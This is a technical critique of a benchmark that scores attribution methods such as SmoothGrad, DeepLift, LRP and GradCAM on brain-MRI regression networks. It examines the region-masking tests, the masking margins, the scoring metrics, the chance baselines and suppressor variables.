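Training a new network on scans with the region removed is better than the usual deletion test, where the prediction may get worse simply because the hole is unfamiliar to the network. The new network is trained with the same hole in every scan, so it can adapt to the hole and learn to use other sources of information. If it still fails, the rest of the brain probably contains little that would help on its own.

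Training the networks takes a lot of computing time. The group used about 36,600 scans, 80% of the total, for training, and each network took roughly two days on a high-end graphics processor. Training two networks for each of ten targets would take about 40 days on one such processor.

The hole also has to come from a general atlas. If each hole matched the person's own hippocampus, the network could predict the volume from the size of the hole.

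The test shows only what can be predicted from the rest of the brain alone. A network given the complete scan may still use other regions together with the target, for example as suppressor variables, and more data would not fix this limit.

### Results for the ten targets

The group picked targets that cover different regions and kinds of measurement, have clear boundaries in standard atlases, and vary enough between people for a model to learn them. The last two columns give the share of significantly correlated voxels that lie inside the target mask, before and after the correction.

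| Target | *K* | R², raw | R², corrected | R², region masked | Voxels in mask, raw | Voxels in mask, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, intensity (right) | 75 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 15% | 100% |
| Putamen, intensity (left) | 20 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 16% | 97% |
| Hippocampus, volume (left) | 45 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 11% | 90% |
| Caudate, volume (left) | 25 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 14% | 99% |
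| Lateral ventricle, volume (left) | 55 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 42% | 97% |
| Brain stem, volume | 15 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 10% | 45% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness (right) | 100 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 8% | 60% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness (left) | 325 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 7% | 52% |
| Gyrus rectus, area (left) | 425 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 6% | 97% |
| Orbital gyrus, area (left) | 145 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 13% | 96% |

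The correction works very well for most targets, and the caudate is the best example. The network predicts the caudate's corrected volume almost as well as its raw volume, and it loses nearly all of that ability when the region is masked. The correction has therefore removed the shared variation and left a target that is still easy to learn.

The corrected targets are usually harder to predict than the raw ones. Some of the raw accuracy may have come from shared variation, which the correction removes. Measurement noise may also contribute, because the correction removes real differences between people but leaves the noise, which becomes a larger share of the remaining variation. Thickness and area, which are noisier measures than subcortical volume, have the lowest R² after correction. The drop in R² does not measure either effect exactly, because each R² is a share of a different total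 and the raw figures come from the validation scans, a different group of people from the test set.

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. The group chose *K* by picking the correlation map best confined to the target, so a high share of voxels inside the mask partly reflects that choice. The column also counts voxels regardless of how strong their correlations are. The maps used 5,000 scans, but the networks trained on more than seven times as many, so they could have learned from correlations too weak to show up in the maps. The masked R² avoids these problems and is the main reason to believe that the targets are local.

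Even a masked R² of 0.04 is probably not due to chance, though. It implies a correlation of at least 0.2 between the predicted and true values, and with over 4,500 people in the test set, chance would rarely produce a correlation above 0.05. So something outside the masked region carries a little information about the hippocampus, and the same is true for the caudate. But the masked R² values are small compared with 0.72 and 0.88 for the complete scans, and so little information could hardly explain a map that put most of its score far from the target.

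Whether these results also show that the opposite side of the brain is a poor proxy depends on what the mask covered. The companion manuscript refers only to "the target region", which most naturally means the left hippocampus. If the mask covered only that side, the right hippocampus was visible throughout the test and was of little use. The mask held 90% of the correlated voxels, which fits this reading, because a left-only mask should have held only about half of them if the right hippocampus still tracked the target. If the mask covered both sides, neither figure is evidence about the right hippocampus.

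### The brain stem and cortical thickness

The brain stem does not pass the test. With the region masked, the network still has an R² of 0.31, about 40% of what it achieves with the complete scan, and fewer than half of the correlated voxels are inside the mask. Siegel and colleagues write in several places that performance fell to near zero for every target. In their supplement, they mention minor exceptions for the brain stem and the ventricles, which they attribute to these regions' extensive connections and large, well-defined shape. Neither statement quite matches the table, where the ventricle is not an exception, with a masked R² of 0.00, and the brain stem's 0.31 is too large to call minor.

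The brain stem also had the fewest components removed of any target, so some of the shared variation may remain. Removing more might have helped, but it might also have removed the local signal. A network trained on this target could therefore be using information from other regions for much of its prediction, and a map that marks those regions could be correct.

A masked R² of zero could mean that the information is gone, or that the network was too weak to find it or did not train properly on masked scans. The brain stem failure is useful here because it shows that the masked networks can find leftover information when there is enough of it. Running the same test on the raw IDPs, where proxy features should keep R² high, would be a more direct check, but the group reports no such result.

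Both thickness targets have a masked R² of zero, even though only 60% of the correlated voxels for the postcentral gyrus and 52% for the short insular gyrus are inside the mask. The most likely explanation is that the correlations outside the mask are real but very weak. With 5,000 scans, a voxel can correlate significantly with the target and still be almost useless for predicting it. Some of these voxels could be in the matching fold on the other side of the brain, which the correction does not affect.

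The masked result is also less reassuring for thickness than for the caudate. Even with the complete scan, the network reaches only 0.27 for the short insular gyrus, so it learns this signal poorly even where the signal is strongest. It might miss a weaker version elsewhere in the brain. It seems fair to treat the insular target as probably local, but with noticeably less confidence than the caudate or the putamen.

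### Two millimetres or twenty

How much these results prove depends on how wide the masked region was, which the companion manuscript reports inconsistently. The main text reports that the group widened each region by 20 mm before setting it to zero, but the appendix gives 2 mm. The main text also gives 20 mm for the mask in which they counted correlated voxels.

The 20 mm margin is probably the correct one. Siegel and colleagues explain how they count false positives in the benchmark by referring to their earlier finding that places more than 2 cm from the target contain effectively no information about it. They could conclude this from a test with a 20 mm margin, but would have had no reason to specify 2 cm if the margin had been 2 mm.

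A rough calculation for the count of correlated voxels supports the same conclusion. If the left hippocampus is approximated as a rod 4 cm long with a volume of 4 millilitres, widening it by 2 mm gives a mask of about 8 millilitres, and widening it by 20 mm gives one of about 140. In a brain of about 1,300 millilitres, these masks fill less than 1% and roughly a tenth of the volume. Before the correction, correlated voxels were spread widely over the brain, and 11% of them fell inside the mask. That is about the share one would expect if the mask had been widened by 20 mm, and far more than if it had been widened by 2 mm.

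A 2 mm margin was also unlikely to reduce R² to zero. The alignment only shifts, rotates, stretches and shears the whole brain, so an individual's caudate often does not line up exactly with the atlas. In many people, parts of it would stick out of a narrow mask, and the network could use those parts.

If the margin was 20 mm, the test shows only that the information lies within about 2 cm of the structure, not that it lies in the structure itself. Yet when the group scores attribution maps, it widens the target region by only 2 mm. In the rod example, the scoring counts about 8 millilitres as correct, while the masking test removed about 140. The masking test therefore cannot establish whether a high score in the other 132 millilitres is a mistake.

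That gap contains a lot of anatomy. The lateral ventricle runs alongside the caudate, and the amygdala sits directly in front of the hippocampus. Suppose a network judged the size of the caudate partly from the shape of the ventricle, and a map correctly marked both. Most of the ventricle lies more than 2 mm from the caudate, so the map's marks there would count as wrong. The masking test would not have revealed that the network was using the ventricle, because it blanked out much of the ventricle together with the caudate.

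This may be a modest problem for two reasons. The caudate correction uses the other subcortical measures, including ventricle volume, so it should already have removed most of the simple relationship between the caudate and the ventricles. The correlation map for the pallidum also appears to fit closely to an outline only 2 mm wider than the structure. But neither is a test of what a network can learn, and the ventricles' shape could carry information that their volume does not.

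Siegel and colleagues write that any attribution outside the target can be "confidently interpreted" as a failure of the method, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. For scores more than 2 cm from the target, the claim is well supported for most targets, though the brain stem is a clear exception. Within 2 cm, it depends on the correction having worked as intended. Repeating the masking test with several margins between 2 and 20 mm would show how quickly the information decreases with distance.

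A smaller mismatch is that the companion manuscript describes an 18-layer ResNet, while the benchmark uses the 50-layer version. The masking test therefore shows only what the smaller network could not detect. The larger one might detect slightly more, but a large difference seems unlikely because the masked results are very close to zero for most targets.

The University of Tübingen validation project is continuing this work, with plans to use up to 100,000 scans from UK Biobank and NAKO, another large population study.

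## Computing the maps and scoring them

Siegel and colleagues trained a network for each target, computed attribution maps for people the network had not seen, processed the maps and compared them with the target's mask. Several choices in these steps can change a score considerably even when the attribution method stays the same.

The networks are 3D ResNet-50s, as in the brain-age example. The group again used 80% of the people for training and split the rest evenly between validation and testing. They trained each network to minimise squared error over 150,000 updates of eight scans each, or about 33 passes through the training set. They used the validation set mainly to choose the learning rate, and the test set for the maps.

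The researchers chose methods already used in brain research, based on counts of each method's uses in two reviews of explainable AI in medical imaging, published in 2022 and 2023. In the first review, GradCAM and its close relatives account for 23 of 42 uses in brain imaging, and LRP for five. In the second, GradCAM accounts for nine of 22 and LRP for three. SmoothGrad appears only once across both reviews. LRP ranks second only narrowly, since the next methods have three uses in the first review and two in the second.

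### Sensitivity and contribution

Write $f(x)$ for the network's prediction from a scan $x$, $x_i$ for the brightness of voxel $i$, and $R_i$ for the score that a method gives to that voxel. The simplest score is the gradient:

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

One backward pass through the network gives this local slope for every voxel, but the resulting maps are noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (*SmoothGrad*, 2017) tracked the gradient with respect to a single pixel while changing a photograph imperceptibly. The gradient fluctuated strongly, so its value at any one image means little.

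Their solution, SmoothGrad, is to make $n$ copies of the image, add different random noise to each and average the gradients:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\left(x + e_k\right), \qquad e_k \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

The benchmark uses the software's defaults of 20 copies and a noise level of 0.1, so $\sigma$ is a tenth of the difference between the brightest and darkest values in the scan. Smilkov's group recommended noise of 10% to 20% and saw little change beyond 50 copies, but they judged the maps by eye. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) could measure the effect because they used computer-generated scenes in which a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" determines the right object. SmoothGrad did best with 5% noise and 300 copies. With at least 10% noise and no more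 than 100 copies, the share of the score on the right object fell by at least 0.10. So the benchmark's settings were probably not tuned in SmoothGrad's favour, although the best settings for brain scans could be different.

SmoothGrad relies on the network responding to the noisy copies much as it does to the original. Noise at a tenth of the full brightness range may not be a small change in a scan where neighbouring tissues can differ only slightly in brightness. The range also depends on the extreme values, so one unusually bright blood vessel would increase the noise everywhere in the brain.

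The gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, which is different from contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a model that predicts someone's capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment looks more important. But if the person has put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 and the second only 10,000. Input × Gradient calculates these contributions:

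$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

This assumes that zero is a sensible point of comparison. A voxel with a value of zero always gets a score of zero, however much the network relies on it. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is zero, the ball always gets a score of zero.

Siegel and colleagues object to Input × Gradient for a similar reason, since zero brightness in a brain scan means empty space or an artefact. This objection doesn't quite fit their own setup because, according to the companion manuscript, they subtracted 232.55 from every voxel and divided by 414.41 before giving the scan to the network. If the benchmark used the same numbers, an input of zero is a dim grey, and the empty background has a value of −0.56. Input × Gradient could then give nonzero scores to empty space and zero to tissue of that shade.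 The arbitrary reference point is still a problem, but not in the way the group describes. Arras and colleagues expected Input × Gradient to be very sensitive to this kind of preprocessing.

### An average brain as the reference

DeepLift lets the researcher choose the reference. It compares the scan with a reference image $\bar{x}$ and multiplies the difference at each voxel by a modified gradient. The modification concerns the network's nonlinear steps, which in a ResNet are mostly rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Where the ordinary gradient uses the slope of this step at the current input, DeepLift uses the average slope between the reference and the scan:

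$$g = \frac{h(z) - h(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}}$$

Here $h$ is the nonlinear step, and $z$ and $\bar{z}$ are its inputs for the scan and the reference. Suppose a ReLU receives 3 for the reference brain and −1 for this person's scan. The ordinary slope at −1 is zero, so the gradient doesn't reflect that the unit has switched off. DeepLift captures the change by using the ratio (0 − 3)/(−1 − 3) = 0.75 instead. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the 2017 paper that introduced DeepLift, presents this as an advantage over most gradient-based methods.

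The benchmark's reference is the average T1-weighted scan of 10,000 people from the training set. A voxel as bright as it is in the reference gets no score, which seems reasonable for a target that measures how unusual a structure is. But the brains are imperfectly aligned, so their average is blurrier than any real scan. Every real scan therefore differs from the reference along the folds of the cortex and other sharp edges, even where the person's anatomy is ordinary.

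The choice of reference can matter more than the choice of method. Arras and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference to the image. With a reference of average colour, 71% of the score fell on the right object, compared with only 27% with a black reference. Siegel and colleagues call an average-brightness reference an ad hoc choice, and prefer SmoothGrad partly because it needs no reference. SmoothGrad does need a noise level. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that studies should report them with the map.

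### Passing the prediction back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced by Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), starts with the network's output and divides it among the neurons in the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons in the next layer down, and repeats this until the scores reach the voxels. The resulting map depends heavily on the rules for dividing the scores.

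Suppose neuron $j$ receives a contribution $a_i w_{ij}$ from each neuron $i$ below it, where $a_i$ is that neuron's activity and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection. The contributions and a constant (the bias) add up to $z_j$. The epsilon rule divides the score in proportion to the contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by values near zero. The alpha-beta rule, as *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, a 2017 tutorial, defines it, treats positive and negative contributions separately:

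$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^+} - \beta \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, this becomes the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions. The benchmark also uses $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$.

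A hypothetical neuron shows how much the rules differ. It has a score of 2, no bias, and contributions of 6, 2 and −6 from inputs A, B and C.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, with $\epsilon = 0$ | 6 | 2 | −6 |
| Z-plus | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |

Each row adds up to 2. If only the size of a score counts and not its sign, C is as important as A under the epsilon rule, less important under alpha-beta and irrelevant under z-plus. Ignoring negative contributions may help a map outline a dog in a photograph, but Siegel and colleagues suggest that it can produce flawed maps in regression, where the network predicts a number and what lowers that number matters as much as what raises it.

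The benchmark tests four combinations of rules. All use the epsilon rule in the last layer and either z-plus or alpha-beta in the middle layers. In the first layer, two keep the middle layers' rule and two use a flat rule, which spreads each neuron's score evenly over its input voxels. Combinations like these are standard because they worked well on photographs, but even on photographs the best rule depended on the network. The 2017 tutorial reports that alpha 2, beta 1 worked well on one image classifier, while z-plus was more stable on a deeper one.

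Input × Gradient is the simplest version of LRP: the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 0$ in every layer. *Not Just a Black Box*, a 2016 paper, derived this result, and Ancona and colleagues proved it for networks whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs. The argument works backwards from the output:

1. At the output, LRP starts with a score of $f$. This is the output multiplied by its gradient with respect to itself, which is 1.
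2. Suppose the scores in some layer are already activity times gradient, so that $R_j = a_j \, \partial f / \partial a_j$.
3. A ReLU that is switched on passes its input through unchanged, so $a_j = z_j$. One that is switched off has an activity of zero and therefore a score of zero.
4. In the epsilon rule, $z_j$ then cancels:

$$R_i = \sum_{j \text{ on}} \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j} \, z_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_i \sum_{j \text{ on}} w_{ij} \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}$$

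5. The scores one layer down are also activity times gradient. Repeating the step down to the voxels gives $x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$.

Increasing $\epsilon$ changes the result only gradually. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a 2026 study of networks that predict a chaotic system, LRP with $\epsilon = 0.1$ gave a smoother version of Input × Gradient.

The result applies to a ResNet-50 because its other operations work the same way. If Input × Gradient and one of the LRP combinations give very different maps for the same brain, the difference must come from the choice of rules and related settings, not from passing scores backwards.

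### A coarse map from the last layer

GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which contains many small images called feature maps, each showing where one learned pattern occurs. Write $A^k$ for feature map $k$. GradCAM averages the gradient over all positions in that map to get a single weight $c_k$, adds up the weighted maps and removes the negative values:

$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k c_k A^k\right)$$

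It then enlarges $H$ to the size of the scan. This assumes that the last layer still shows where the relevant features are, and that they are large enough to appear on its coarse grid. A standard ResNet-50 shrinks an image about 32-fold along each side, so one grid cell covers a block roughly 3 cm wide. That block contains about 33,000 voxels, while the caudate contains about 4,000. The group also tried earlier layers, which have finer grids.

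GradCAM's last step seems a poor fit for regression. If a person's caudate is smaller than expected from the rest of their brain, the features that show this lower the prediction, so GradCAM may delete them and leave only those that raised it. Corrected IDPs average zero, so this could affect roughly half the people in the test set, and some maps could be blank. Arras and colleagues found blank GradCAM maps in their tests on a classification task and excluded them.

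Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but also discards negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass. Excitation backpropagation is LRP with the z-plus rule in every layer. Guided GradCAM multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map, which adds fine detail.

### From raw scores to a finished map

Siegel and colleagues process every map in four steps before scoring it:

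1. Take the absolute value of every score.
2. Smooth the map with a Gaussian filter that is 4 mm wide at half its height.
3. Divide the map by its 99th percentile, the value that 99% of its voxels do not exceed.
4. Set everything below the 99th percentile to zero.

The first step discards the sign, so it no longer matters whether a voxel raised or lowered the prediction. The group does this because the mask shows where the information is, not whether it should raise or lower the prediction. That makes sense for a test of location, but a map that marked the caudate and got every sign wrong would score as well as one that got every sign right, so the benchmark cannot show whether the signs are reliable. Researchers do use the signs; in the multiple sclerosis comparison, for example, the group's main analysis kept only the scores that raised the predicted age.

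A score for an attribution map can take the sign of the attributions into account. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, a 2026 study of image classifiers, separately measures whether positive attributions fall inside the expert's mask and whether negative ones fall outside it. This approach would not carry over directly to brain volumes, because correct negative attributions can also lie inside the target.

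Smoothing blurs fine detail so that a map is penalised less for scores just outside the mask. Because the benchmark takes absolute values before smoothing, noise that flips between positive and negative leaves small positive scores instead of cancelling out. For example, neighbouring voxels with scores of +1 and −1 average to 1 in this order, but would average to zero if smoothing came first. SmoothGrad has an advantage over Input × Gradient and DeepLift, as the benchmark runs them, because only SmoothGrad averages 20 gradients with their signs intact, which cancels some of the noise before absolute values are taken.

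Dividing by the 99th percentile does not change the benchmark's three scores, because they all compare values within a single map. It only makes maps easier to average and display together.

The cutoff removes most of the map, but how much of the brain remains depends on whether the percentile includes the empty background. The image has about 7.2 million voxels. A brain stretched to fit the standard template fills about 1.8 million of them, more than its natural volume because the template is large. The left caudate has about 4,000 voxels. Treating it as a rod 5 cm long and adding the group's 2 mm scoring margin gives roughly 8,400.

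| Percentile taken over | Voxels kept | Compared with the widened caudate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | about 72,000 | 9 times as many |
| The brain only | about 18,000 | 2 times as many |

Siegel and colleagues do not say which they used, but they probably counted the background, since they say they used lower cutoffs for photographs because photographs have less background than brain scans. If so, a "99th percentile" map can still mark about 4% of the brain.

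### Three scores

Siegel and colleagues make a mask for each person by warping the target region from an atlas to fit that person's anatomy. They then add the 2 mm margin.

Relevance mass accuracy (RMA), which Arras and colleagues introduced, is the share of the map's total score that falls inside the mask $M$. With absolute values it is

$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} |R_i|}{\sum_{i} |R_i|}$$

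As with the artificial lesions, a map does not have to fill the mask to get a perfect score on this measure.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of scans in which the target ranks among the three highest-scoring brain regions. The group divides the brain into 191 regions and scores each by the 99th percentile of the map's values inside it. For regions that exist on both sides of the brain, they keep only the higher-scoring side, which leaves 101 regions. They allow three places because small neighbouring regions often rank very high and may carry real information about the target's boundary.

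The false positive rate (FPR) measures how often a map has high values more than 2 cm from the target. The group widens the mask by 2 cm and finds the 99th percentile of the map's values inside the widened mask. Any higher value outside it is a false positive. They describe the FPR as the percentage of cases in which this happens but do not specify how many such voxels a scan needs, so read literally, one is enough. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, a 2025 paper on medical images, uses a similar name, "false positive attribution rate", for a different measure, 1 − RMA.

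Here is an invented map for a network that predicts the volume of the left caudate, after all the processing.

| Place | Total score | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Left caudate, with margin | 36,000 | 8 |
| Left putamen | 20,000 | 6 |
| Left cerebellar cortex | 40,000 | 10 |
| Everywhere else | 24,000 | 3 or less in every region |

The RMA is 36,000/120,000, or 30%. The caudate ranks second, so the map counts as a hit. Suppose the 99th percentile of values within 2 cm of the caudate is 7. The cerebellum is farther away and has values above 10, so the map also counts as a false positive. The benchmark needs more than one score because a map can highlight the target but give an irrelevant region higher values.

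### What a meaningless map would score

If a map spread its scores over the brain at random, its average RMA would equal the mask's share of the brain. For the widened caudate, this is about 0.5%. For the brain stem, with a volume of about 20 millilitres, it is about 1.7%. The same RMA is therefore a little more impressive for a small region than for a large one. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, a 2026 paper on attribution in genetics, corrects for this kind of difference with

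$$\frac{s - \pi}{1 - \pi}$$

where $s$ is the score and $\pi$ is what chance would give. The result is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect map. *xaitimesynth*, a 2026 software package for testing attribution methods on time series, can also adjust some of its scores for the size of the correct area.

In this benchmark the correction would hardly matter, lowering an RMA of 30% to 29.7% for the caudate and about 28.8% for the brain stem. Blur is a bigger problem. If a map evenly marks a structure and everything within 5 mm of it, and both structures are approximated as rods, the RMA is about 45% for the caudate and 60% for the brain stem, although the map is equally precise for both. A large structure has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share of the attribution falls outside it.

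Tests on other images show a similar pattern, and the effect differs between methods. When Arras and colleagues kept only large objects, the average RMA of the plain gradient rose from 0.49 to 0.82, while that of LRP rose only from 0.85 to 0.91. Task difficulty may explain part of the increase, because the small or partly hidden objects they removed were also harder for the network. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on photographs of skin lesions, using a measure of overlap instead of RMA, and ranked GradCAM sixth for small lesions and third for large ones. The size of the target can change which method looks better, and subtracting a chance level does not fix this. Comparing methods on the same target is safer than comparing one method's scores across targets.

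The TPR expected by chance is about 3%, because three regions picked at random from 101 would include the target in 3/101 of scans. Real noise would favour small regions somewhat, because the 99th percentile varies more when a region has fewer voxels. But a TPR of 90% is far above chance for any target.

A high TPR can overstate a map's accuracy. Only about 40 of the caudate's 4,000 voxels lie above its 99th percentile, so a small bright spot can produce a hit even when most of the map's score is elsewhere. Merging left and right can also produce false hits. If the group merged them for the TPR as it did for the brain-age analysis, as their description implies, a map that marked only the right caudate would count as a hit for the left one. The RMA would reveal this mistake, but the FPR might not, because parts of the two caudates lie within 2 cm of each other.

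The FPR has the opposite chance level. The threshold is the value that 1% of the nearby voxels exceed, and in a random map about 1% of the distant voxels, more than 10,000, would exceed it too. Almost every random map would therefore count as a false positive, so an FPR of 50% is poor but much better than random. The threshold also penalizes very narrow maps. The area within 2 cm of the caudate has about 155,000 voxels, so the threshold is roughly the value of the 1,550th brightest. If a map marked only a few hundred voxels in the middle of the caudate, the threshold would be close to zero, and even a faint speck elsewhere in the brain would make the map a false positive.

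Random scores are also an easy baseline to beat, because real maps have structure even when they are wrong. They may follow edges or favour the middle of the image. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) compared standard methods for locating disease on X-rays with controls matched for size. The methods beat the controls for only two to four of seven findings. According to the paper, a score without such a baseline cannot show whether a method located the disease or just marked likely positions.

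Siegel and colleagues describe no untrained network or edge filter like those Oliveira's group used. Their scans are aligned, so the caudate is in nearly the same place in everyone, and a method that always marked the centre of the brain would do fairly well on it. The variety of targets helps somewhat, because no fixed pattern could do well on the caudate, the gyrus rectus and the postcentral gyrus alike. A stricter check would be to score the hippocampus network's maps with the caudate's mask. A score well above chance would show how well a method can do by marking the same places regardless of the target.

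### How the cutoff and the chart change the picture

The cutoff can greatly raise the RMA without any change to the attribution method. For example, a map might have a value of 1 throughout the widened caudate and 0.01 in the rest of the brain. Over 1.8 million voxels, the low values add up to about 17,900, compared with 8,400 for the caudate, so the RMA is only 32%. A cutoff that keeps 72,000 voxels removes nearly all of the low values and raises the RMA to 93%.

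Removing faint background values is reasonable, but the cutoff also removes faint errors spread over the whole brain without penalty, and it leaves strong false peaks in place. It therefore favours methods whose errors are mostly faint noise.

Aksoy shows that a cutoff can also change the ranking of methods. For four of the seven methods, the table gives the overlap between the lesion and the pixels above a given fraction of the normalised map's range.

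| Method | Cutoff 0.3 | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| GradCAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

LIME fits a simple model to the network's responses when parts of the image change, and XRAI scores whole patches of an image. LIME ranks last of the four methods at the lowest cutoff and first at the highest, and GradCAM and the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients change places. In the X-ray paper, changing the cutoff also moved the accuracy measure, by 0.236 to 0.553 depending on the method used to locate the disease, and the conventional cutoff of 0.5 was not the best for either baseline method.

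Aksoy proposes averaging over 19 cutoffs from 0.05 to 0.95. This is better than picking one, but some of the headline numbers exaggerate the problem. The reported swings of more than 200 percentage points are relative to very small overlaps, and in the most extreme case the overlap itself fell from 0.090 to 0.020. To compute the average, Aksoy adds up the overlap over a range 0.9 wide but fails to divide by 0.9, so LIME appears to lose exactly 10% at every cutoff even though its overlap never changes. Neither point affects the changes in ranking.

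Siegel and colleagues' cutoff is less vulnerable to this problem because a percentile keeps about the same number of voxels from every map, whatever the method's typical range of values. They tested cutoffs at the 0th, 80th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles and chose the 99th because it gave the highest scores in nearly all cases. When they instead gave each method its best cutoff for each task, the scores and rankings were almost the same, so the common cutoff did not put any method at much of a disadvantage. This doesn't show that the ranking would be the same at the 90th percentile or with no cutoff, because the best cutoff was nearly always the 99th percentile.

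The main results chart can also make a small difference look decisive. For each task, the group rescales the RMAs so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1:

$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Rescaling turns RMAs of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 into 1, 0.5 and 0, and does the same to RMAs of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10. Adding one very poor method to a row would also make the others look better. The group rescales to emphasise differences between methods rather than between tasks. Only the original values, listed in a supplementary table, show how much of a map falls in the right place.

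## When a correct map should mark places outside the region

Relevance mass accuracy (RMA) counts every score outside the target region as an error, and the false positive rate (FPR) penalises high scores more than 2 cm from the region. These penalties are fair only if the network uses nothing outside the region. Siegel and colleagues infer that this condition holds from their region-masking test, in which a new network given everything except the region could hardly predict most of the targets. The companion manuscript concludes that the models are "learning solely from the specified anatomical regions".

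The test does not support that conclusion, because a network given the whole scan could still use the rest of the brain to interpret the region. A correct map would then mark both the region and the places outside it that the network used.

### Features that help without carrying information

Suppose a blood marker is normally around 20 in women and 30 in men, and a disease raises it by 5 in both. A reading of 26 is worrying in a woman but normal in a man. A model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose the disease more accurately. This is true even if the disease is equally common in both sexes, in which case sex is called a suppressor variable.

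*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) uses a case like this to show how an explanation can mislead. A clinician who sees that sex has a large influence on the model may conclude that sex is related to the disease. The paper builds on 2014 work by Stefan Haufe and colleagues, who showed that the weights of linear models in brain imaging can be misread in the same way. In the simplest version, one feature contains the signal plus a disturbance, $x_1 = s + d$, and the other contains only the disturbance, $x_2 = d$. The best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers the signal exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the two features look equally important, although $x_2$ contains no signal.

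The 2021 paper separates two meanings of "important". A feature can be important because it influences the model's output, or because it has a statistical relationship with the target. Suppressors are important only in the first sense. The group argues that people usually assume the second sense when they read an explanation, and proposes that a feature must at least have a statistical relationship with the target to count as important.

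They tested this on images of 8 × 8 pixels. The class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and an unrelated disturbance appeared in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner contained no information about the class, but a classifier could use it to remove the disturbance from the upper left. They trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets of 1,000 images. Most methods marked the upper right corner, even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. LRP and two methods that shuffle a feature's values scored it higher than the lower left corner, which contained the signal without the disturbance.

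### Which methods mark suppressors

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the result mathematically for two features. The first is the class, coded as −1 or 1, plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$. The second is only noise, with standard deviation $s_2$, and the two noises have a correlation of $c$. The best possible classifier is linear, with weights

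$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $\alpha$ only sets the overall scale. The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noises are uncorrelated, and it can be larger than the weight of the informative feature. If $c$ is 0.8 and the first noise is three times as large as the second, it is 2.4 times as large. Keeping only the highest-scoring features therefore doesn't solve the problem.

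| Method | Score for the suppressor |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $-\alpha c s_1/s_2$ |
| LIME | approximately proportional to the gradient |
| SHAP, treating features as independent | $-\alpha c s_1 x_2/s_2$ |
| Deleting the feature and measuring the extra error | $\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$ |
| Shuffling the feature and measuring the extra error | $2\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$ |
| Pattern, PatternAttribution, FIRM, M-plots | 0 |

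Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations also mark the suppressor. SmoothGrad, Input × Gradient and DeepLift are not in the table, but in a linear model each reduces to the feature's weight, alone or multiplied by the feature's value or its difference from a reference, so they would mark the suppressor too. The usual deletion test of faithfulness would also mark it.

The methods in the last row use the training data as well as the model. Pattern, from the 2014 work, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. For the suppressor, the two parts of this covariance cancel:

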